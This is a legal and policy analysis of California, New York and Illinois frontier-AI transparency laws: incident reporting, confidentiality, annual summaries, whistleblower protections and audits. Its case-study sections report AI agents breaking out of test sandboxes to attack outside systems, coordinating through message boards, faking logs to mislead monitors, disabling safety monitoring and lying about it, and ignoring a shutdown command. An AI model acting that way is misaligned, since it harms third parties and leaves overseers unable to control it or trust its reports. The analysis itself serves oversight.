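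The phrase "governmental entities" is not limited to New York, so the office could apparently send a summary to California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. The Attorney General might then learn about a Californian company's internal models more easily from New York than from Cal OES. SB 53's list of recipients does not include other states, so Cal OES has no equally clear authority to share such information with New York.

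*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. This would suit New York's office, which is inside a financial regulator, and would help states whose own laws don't give them such reports. But a secure channel protects a report only in transit, and each recipient then has to apply its own public-records law. New York's exemption for shared reports applies only to New York's Freedom of Information Law, so it cannot stop an agency in Ohio from releasing its copy. New York's office would need to check the recipient's law before sharing a report and perhaps obtain a written promise of confidentiality.

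California has a similar problem with two of the recipients on its list, federal agencies and the state legislature. A report sent to a federal agency becomes subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. That law protects confidential business information, but federal officials and courts would decide how it applied. The state legislature has a separate open-records law, which SB 53 does not mention. That law has exemptions, including a balancing test, so a report would not automatically become public. But a legislator who received a report could also talk about it, and neither state's act expressly prevents that.

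The phrase "strongly consider" still lets officials share a report that contains trade secrets. They could remove the sensitive passages, send the report only to a few people, or decide that the danger justifies sending all of it. The phrase mainly gives a cautious official a reason to refuse. New York's officials have less legal reason to hesitate, though they may still worry that companies will write less if their reports are shared widely.

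### The annual reports

Most legislators, and perhaps everyone outside government, will learn about the confidential reports mainly through annual summaries. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a summary each year with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the California Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. SB 53 does not set an exact due date, so the first summaries might not appear on 1 January.

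These reports will omit some of what the state receives. Cal OES can leave submissions from the public unreviewed, so a researcher's submission may never be counted. The Attorney General's report will leave out concerns that employees raised only inside their company or with a federal authority. Neither report has to cover internal-use summaries.

New York's first report is due from 1 January 2028 and has a broader scope. It must cover incidents, recent developments, any recommended changes to the act, and any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the report to describe patterns in the internal-use summaries, such as how many companies had tested their internal models for sabotage.

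New York's report goes to nine people: the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both legislative chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's technology committee. California's two reports go to the governor and to the legislature as a whole.

#### Whether the public will see them

Neither act requires the state to publish these reports, but California's will probably become public. SB 53 requires that they go to the legislature under section 9795 of the Government Code, the usual route for agency reports. The California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) publicly lists documents received this way and directs readers to a state website for them. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* also lists earlier reports from the cybersecurity center that runs the AI portal. Even if Cal OES did not post the new reports, anyone could request them,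 because the special exemption does not cover them.

Public access to the annual report is less certain in New York because the act is again loosely drafted. It exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity", which, read alone, would cover the annual report that the office must send to the governor. The better reading is that the exemption covers only incident reports and internal-use summaries, because it appears in a paragraph about sharing those. The legislature would also have had little reason to make the office anonymize the annual report and remove trade secrets if it wanted the report kept secret. The office could settle the matter by putting the report on its website.

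#### How anonymous they can be

Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the law will apply in practice to "a handful of major companies", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but few companies can afford the computing needed to train a frontier model. Because so few companies could have filed a given report, removing the company's name may not hide its identity.

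Suppose Cal OES reported one incident in 2027, in which a model used inside a company deceived its developer. If only one company had described such an event in a system card that year, most readers would guess it was the same incident. They might be wrong, and the company would have trouble correcting them without discussing confidential reports. If the total were two, a competitor that had filed one of the reports would know that another developer had filed the other.

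Disclosure poses a greater risk to employees than to companies. An employer knows which employees worked on a test, so even one sentence about a manager who ignored the results could reveal who complained. SB 53 therefore prohibits the Attorney General from including information in reports that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

Officials can protect identities by giving less detail, such as reporting only the number of incidents in each of the four legal categories, or combining categories when one has only one or two cases. But a line such as "fewer than five incidents" would hardly help a legislator decide whether to change the law. A report of zero would identify no one and could still be informative, especially if companies had publicly described serious failures that year. It would suggest that the definition was too narrow or that companies were not reporting.

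The state could also publish figures about the reporting system, such as how many reports arrived late, how many involved internal use, and how many from the public went unreviewed. Such figures reveal little about any one company and would help legislators judge whether the system works.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting incidents and analyzing them afterwards. Their account of the RAISE Act mentions regular audits, which the final version does not require, but their argument does not depend on them. If 50 copies of an agent deceived a developer in the same way, one company might file a single report and another might file 50, so a total that combined the two would mislead readers. Adding California's total to New York's would also count many incidents twice, because the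 same company often has to report to both states.

These choices matter because SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for future laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count how to sort and prioritize incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. An annual report with a consistent method and a few well-chosen categories would let legislators compare one year with the next. The act leaves that method to Cal OES.

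### New York's power to require more

Section 1429 allows New York's office to adopt rules to carry out the act and to consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. It gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office.

In the first example, the office might require a developer to publish a short account of every critical safety incident within 90 days, explaining what went wrong and what the company had changed. The original report would stay exempt, because the exemption covers only what the state must release, and the state could still require the company to publish a separate document. After the pump accident, the public could learn that a model had ignored a shutdown command, but not the details of how it did so.

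The office would have to write its own redaction rule for such accounts, because the act's existing one would not cover them.

The power to "consider" requirements seems to include the power to impose them, since an office hardly needs legal permission just to consider something. A company challenging the rule would do better to rely on *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The company could argue that the legislature had chosen to keep incidents confidential and the office was reversing that choice. The office would have a good answer, because the legislature specifically mentioned publication requirements and information after an incident.

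In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor had suggested the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Section 1429 would be a weak basis for requiring a kill switch, since a device for shutting down a model is neither a report nor a publication. The legislature would probably have to pass a new law.

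The office is not known to have proposed any rules about publication. EconoTimes reported in November that it had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January. New York agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days before adopting it, so unless the office uses an emergency procedure, the first incident reports will arrive before any new duty to publish can take effect.

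## What the public and the state learned of OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It had not told them to attack another company. SB 53 had been in force for just over six months, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

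### How the facts came out

Hugging Face gave the first public account. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. The table lists the main disclosures that followed. It also draws on Mission Local, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and the state's later lawsuit.

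| Date in 2026 | What became known | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face and taken more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face |
| About 20 July | An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a different test and posted to the website GitHub | OpenAI |
| About 21 July | OpenAI's models had carried out the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Following weeks | Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems | Anthropic and Meta |
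| Early August | OpenAI's agents had coordinated through message boards | OpenAI staff, at the Black Hat security conference |
| 10 August | The break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, in the state's view | A Cal OES official, at a legislative hearing |
| Late August | About 1,200 agents had found a message board, and about 700 had joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization |
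| September | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California's Attorney General, in a lawsuit |

The first reports mentioned two or three models. This was consistent with METR's later figures, because one model can run as hundreds of agents at once, but few readers in July would have imagined 700 attacking agents.

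METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's permission and within limits it set. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers could have prevented. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, praised the report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

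Officials in other states had to rely on the press. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter that cited news stories as evidence. They demanded that the company stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group.

### What Cal OES said

The California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Cal OES is not known to have explained how it applied each part of the definition.

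It is also unclear what OpenAI told Cal OES. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not name them. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI may have sent Cal OES a voluntary report, but neither has said so.

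The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, raised a broader concern at the hearing, saying, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If no company had filed an incident report by then, legislators would have had no obvious way to tell whether no reportable incident had happened or companies were ignoring the law.

### Applying the four categories

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, so it clearly falls outside the first category, which covers access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.

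The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An autonomous cyberattack is the kind of event this covers, but no public estimate of the damage is close to $1 billion. If harm of any size from a foreseen danger counted, companies would have to report almost every autonomous hack that did damage. The spokesperson's comment suggests that Cal OES reads the law more narrowly.

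The third category does not apply because it too requires death or bodily injury, even though the agents' behavior was a loss of control in any ordinary sense. The bill's July 2025 version would probably have covered the attack, since it also counted a loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, and investigating and repairing a breach costs a company money.

The fourth category, deception, is the difficult one because it does not require harm. SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

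METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. If they did so to mislead OpenAI's monitors, they deceived their developer to get around its oversight. OpenAI could argue that the false entries had some other purpose, such as improving the agents' results on the test.

The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI realized it, and the law lists autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. That looks like strong evidence that the risk was greater than OpenAI had believed, although OpenAI could argue that the agents were seeking the answers to a test and did limited damage.

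Cal OES therefore seems right about three of the categories and open to challenge on the fourth. Snow testified before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the logs. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI's duty would depend on when it learned of the deception. Cal OES is not known to have revisited its view after METR's report.

New York's identical definition would have led to the same argument had it been in force.

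### The other incidents

By Fortune's count in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent gained access to an Australian government health database in June. Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). SB 53 would not have shortened the delay, because it does not require developers to notify the victims of an incident.

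On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

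The agent that made no denial weakened a safeguard, but it probably falls outside the deception category because an agent that misreads its instructions and acts openly has not deceived anyone. The other agent's false denial makes its case harder to decide. OpenAI could argue that the agent lied only after weakening the monitoring, so the lie was not a means of weakening it. An Attorney General could answer that the lie helped keep the monitoring weak by delaying its repair.

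Both sides would then have to argue about catastrophic risk. The harmless explanation favors OpenAI, but OpenAI's uncertainty about the cause does not, since a company that cannot explain why an agent disabled a safeguard can hardly be sure that the risk has stayed the same. Because OpenAI chose to publish both cases, the public learned more in this respect than it would have from a confidential report.

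### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, in a post on LinkedIn. It was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It made these proposals:

- Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation.
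- Those incidents should consist of conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and also "compromise the third party’s confidential information".
- The law should strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal security controls.

The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without proof of injury, and the word "could" would extend it to some near misses. But the conduct must threaten both a third party's security and its confidential information, which excludes much of what happened in 2026. An agent that hijacked a public website might not endanger confidential information, and one that weakened OpenAI's own monitoring would not affect a third party. The third proposal addresses internal security, but it concerns protection rather than incident reporting. None of the proposals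 would make incident reports public.

Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller rivals might struggle to afford the new safeguards. An expert quoted in the same article thought that OpenAI might sincerely want to prevent a disaster and also want to protect its lead. OpenAI said that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

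The concern about competition is reasonable, but legislators could address it by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement. The narrow definition is a better reason for caution, because it covers the attack that had already embarrassed OpenAI but would not require the company to report several other kinds of failure.

Senator Wiener seems to have grown more critical of the existing law over the summer. In July he told KQED that the law was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident, and that abandoning it had been a mistake. His claim about coverage is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model acting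 autonomously without a user's request. No injury was necessary. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, much as it could under SB 53's deception category.

Newsom's office defended the governor's choice. A spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

No bill to amend SB 53's reporting rules is known to have followed OpenAI's request. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, which left little time for a new proposal. The next legislature convenes on 7 December and can consider both OpenAI's request and the state's November recommendations.

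### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He already had some influence over the company. In 2025 he had cleared its corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, as Shopifreaks reported.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and Bonta did not present the suit as an enforcement of it. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on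 a breach of another statute.

He had practical reasons to choose the older laws. After Cal OES's statement in August, the state would have found it awkward to argue that OpenAI had failed to report a critical safety incident. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, while the Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices generally.

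The choice of law also affects what the state can win. Bonta is seeking a court order against the dangerous practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). 400 of these penalties would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53's enforcement clause does not mention court orders.

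#### What Bonta alleges about OpenAI's statements

Bonta argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with strong monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company overlooked or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

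He also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, as Headwaters Wire reported. The framework is a voluntary policy, so it is unclear whether breaking it would violate SB 53. That matters much less under the Unfair Competition Law, because a company can mislead people with a promise in any document.

#### What the investigation uncovered

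OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control, over four times the number of cases Fortune had counted a month earlier. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since OpenAI could have grouped several events into one published case or used a looser definition when reporting to the state. Still, the difference suggests that the public had seen only part of the company's record.

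If his account is accurate, Bonta, the state's chief law enforcement officer, did not get much more even with subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes that it is uncooperative. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it had "engaged constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support that point, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

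Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits brought their own unfair-competition case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports for the incidents it lists, which include an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police.

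### How much came from SB 53

SB 53 is not known to have forced the public disclosure of any fact about the Hugging Face attack. Most of the information came from companies that disclosed it voluntarily, and OpenAI did so only after the victim had. A company with weaker defenses might never have noticed the attack, and OpenAI might then have taken longer to discover it or decided not to disclose it. KQED pointed out that California requires companies to disclose data breaches when they are hacked, but has no similar rule for a developer whose model hacks another company.

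The statute required OpenAI to disclose some related information about its risk assessments when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. But OpenAI was already publishing detailed system cards before the statute took effect, and would probably have published Astra's anyway.

The state may have learned more through confidential reporting. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the models that summer, it had to send Cal OES a summary. That summary may or may not have mentioned the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May, and nobody outside OpenAI and the state can check.

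If Cal OES maintains the view Snow gave in August, its first annual summary of incidents does not have to mention the Hugging Face attack.

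## What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can use the published frameworks and transparency reports to compare a company's promises with its later announcements, but they cannot compare either with what the company tells the state in confidence.

### What researchers have measured

No study from 2026 appears to have graded companies' documents against SB 53 clause by clause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) came closest by measuring how much a reader could learn about changes to a framework from the company's own account of them.

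Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with any changelog or announcement that explained a revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions and checked whether each commitment had changed materially, for example in its scope or in how firmly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would know about it.

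Companies had explained eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They explained 140 of these changes clearly (36%), mentioned the general subject of another 134 but not what had changed (34%), and left out the remaining 118 (30%). xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them.

Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to make 70% of these changes clear, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company described the thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the update.

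None of this necessarily violates SB 53, which requires a company to justify a material modification but not to list what it changed, so readers may have to find the missing promise themselves. Companies failed to make clear 60% of the changes in the three revisions they explained before the act took effect, and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

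Readers also need the old text to make the comparison, and SB 53 does not expressly require companies to keep it online. Anthropic's statutory framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. Zhu took 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions of companies' frameworks. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show the changes, and would take a company almost no work to produce.

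The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the finding that companies never mentioned 30% of changes is more reliable than the finding that they failed to make 64% clear. Some of the documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are also voluntary policies rather than the frameworks SB 53 requires.

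Other researchers compare companies' commitments at a single point in time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compared commitments on incidents and found that Google DeepMind had no published framework for reporting serious ones. SB 53 now requires every large developer to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, so later comparisons should have fewer gaps. These comparisons grade companies' documents, so a good grade doesn't show that a company does what its document says.

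### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" for cybersecurity, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

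The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to have safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

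OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have done so before the release. The group also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for working independently. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts.

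The complaint has some force, because a promise does little to bind a company that can decide what it means when the time comes to keep it. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow a framework, so a sincere misreading would not clearly excuse OpenAI. But a court might hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already noted that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation of a framework.

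The Attorney General could also have had trouble establishing which document bound OpenAI. The company did not announce its separate statutory framework until May, so in February the Preparedness Framework was the natural candidate.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome had become public by early December. The Midas Project could not sue, and SB 53 does not entitle it to a reply. The group could make a serious accusation from the published documents but could not settle it, because OpenAI held the evidence about autonomy.

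### Journalists, legislators and investors

Journalists can use the published documents to ask a company specific questions, as Nolan did. The documents are less useful for discovering incidents the company has not mentioned. The first news of such an incident has to come from a victim, an employee or the company itself, as it did with the Hugging Face attack.

Legislators can use the frameworks as evidence of whether the law works. If every company writes that it "may" consult outside experts, a committee can reasonably conclude that voluntary wording is not producing firm commitments. But legislators may have to vote on a broader definition of an incident without knowing how many reports the current definition has produced.

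*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that investors can use assessments of frameworks to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that businesses that build products on a model can use them to look for liabilities they might inherit. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* advises business customers to include transparency reports, audit summaries and "incident disclosures" in their checks on AI suppliers. Customers may not be able to get the incident disclosures, since all three state laws keep incident reports confidential. A large customer can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to disclose incidents, and a major investor can ask to see internal assessments under a confidentiality agreement, but members of the public lack that bargaining power.

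### The dispute over the confidential half

Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It may also encourage companies to describe a failure more frankly, because they do not expect their reports to be published. State officials need the facts quickly, and a company that expected publication might have lawyers edit its report first.

Critics object that nobody outside government can tell whether a company has reported honestly or whether the state has responded well. Other developers cannot learn from a failure they never hear about. Confidential reporting also depends on a small state staff who may lack the time or expertise to notice an incomplete report.

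*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the company's written claims could later be used to hold it to account. This argument is persuasive for claims that somebody is likely to test, but less so for a summary of risks from a model that the company never releases, because misstatements in it may never be discovered.

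The dispute is often about whether to publish a whole report, but other industries have found arrangements between full secrecy and full publication.

| System | What stays confidential | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | The identity of the pilot or other worker who reports | A searchable database of reports without identifying details |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Some evidence, such as cockpit recordings | A report on the accident and its probable cause |
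| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Companies' reports to the federal government | Anonymized findings every quarter |
| Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 cyber rules | Technical details that would hinder the company's response | A notice from a named company, normally within four business days of deciding that an incident is material |

#### Aviation

NASA's system supports the argument that confidentiality encourages frankness. People have voluntarily filed more than two million reports with it since 1976. But NASA protects reporters differently from California. It removes their identities before anyone at the aviation regulator sees the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA then publishes many of the accounts so other crews can learn from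 them.

SB 53 does almost the reverse of NASA's reporting program. Cal OES knows which company filed a report and may pass it to the Attorney General, who can sue the company, while the public learns very little about what happened. A company that fears a penalty still has reason to write cautiously. Confidentiality therefore probably encourages frankness less than NASA's experience suggests, especially since developers must report anyway.

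California could not copy NASA's database unchanged, because an AI developer could not stay anonymous the way one pilot among thousands can. The accident board is a better model for serious AI incidents. It usually names the airline or aircraft operator, but federal law prevents people from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The law also bars the board from releasing cockpit recordings but lets it publish the relevant parts of a transcript, so investigators can explain an accident without releasing everything they collected.

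#### Computer security

The 2022 cyber law resembles SB 53 more closely. It gives companies in critical industries 72 hours to report a major attack, exempts the reports from public-records requests, and restricts officials from using them to regulate the company that filed them. The federal cybersecurity agency must publish its anonymized observations, findings and recommendations each quarter. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules, so the law mainly indicates what Congress thought was workable and provides less evidence of how well it works.

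We can test the claim that naming a company is too dangerous against the securities rules, which require a publicly traded company to disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of a material cyberattack. The company can leave out details of its systems if disclosing them would impede its response, and the US Attorney General can delay the notice if publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to AI incidents. But the rules exist to inform investors, so a company may stay silent about an attack that harms others but hardly affects its own business.

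Public investigations can also produce lessons that a short notice cannot. In 2024, the federal Cyber Safety Review Board published a detailed account of how hackers had entered Microsoft's email service and concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had cooperated with the board. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so such a body needs firmer legal protection for other companies to rely on its work.

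These examples support keeping the first report confidential while a company fixes the problem, but not hiding the basic facts indefinitely.

### What employees may report

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems their company would prefer to keep private. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons would qualify, but a sales engineer who happened to see the results probably would not, and neither would an outside contractor. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

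A covered employee may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe that their information shows one or the other. The California Legislature protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

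Cal OES is not on the list, although it receives the company's own reports. An employee who knows that an incident report is false would be safer telling the Attorney General than Cal OES.

Employees outside SB 53's definition still have some protection, because Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. The narrow definition matters most when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, such as fully complying with a weak framework. A safety researcher could report that danger under SB 53, but a colleague in another department might have no protection for doing the same.

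Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee receives monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. If an employee who sues for retaliation shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and an employee who wins may recover legal fees.

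#### Why the press is not on the list

The act gives no reason for leaving out journalists. The drafters may have followed California's general whistleblower law, which also concentrates on reports to officials and managers. They also had a reason specific to AI, since an employee's report might describe a dangerous capability in detail and a journalist might not recognize which parts to withhold. The legislature made a similar point when it exempted employees' reports from the public-records law.

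An employee has no further protected step if the Attorney General does nothing. An employee who goes to a newspaper may lose their job or face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, although other laws may protect some of what they say. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects public disclosure if officials fail to act in time or if the public faces an imminent danger. California could adopt that rule and still require employees to leave out hazardous technical details.

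#### New York and Illinois

The final RAISE Act has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower provisions, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects people who report a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or public body. Section 740 is in some ways broader than SB 53 because it covers former employees and many independent contractors. However, it does not require an AI company to create an anonymous reporting channel or tell its directors about the reports.

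Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee and added its own emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It left out the special rules on burden of proof, temporary relief and legal fees. The public-records exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the employee protections are in section 20, and section 30 deals with the act's relationship to other laws.

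### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws, including by keeping incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of every large frontier developer, starting in 2028.

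The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, describes any material failures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

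This opens more of the confidential material to outside checking than either older law does. The same section of the act contains the redaction rule and the duty to send internal-use summaries. An auditor could therefore check whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret, or compare a one-sentence summary with the 60-page assessment behind it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence about autonomy and told the public whether the company had followed its framework.

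The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not clearly cover it. An auditor would check the company's published procedures for handling incidents but might not look for unreported incidents. The legislature could fix this by extending the audit to the whole act.

A compliance audit also tests a company only against its own promises, so it cannot make a weak framework strong. Companies choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. The act requires publication of the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, which helps readers judge whether the auditor was lenient, but the company may redact parts of the report.

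State officials may see less than the auditor. They receive the redacted report, and if they request access to the report, the company may still apply the permitted redactions. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

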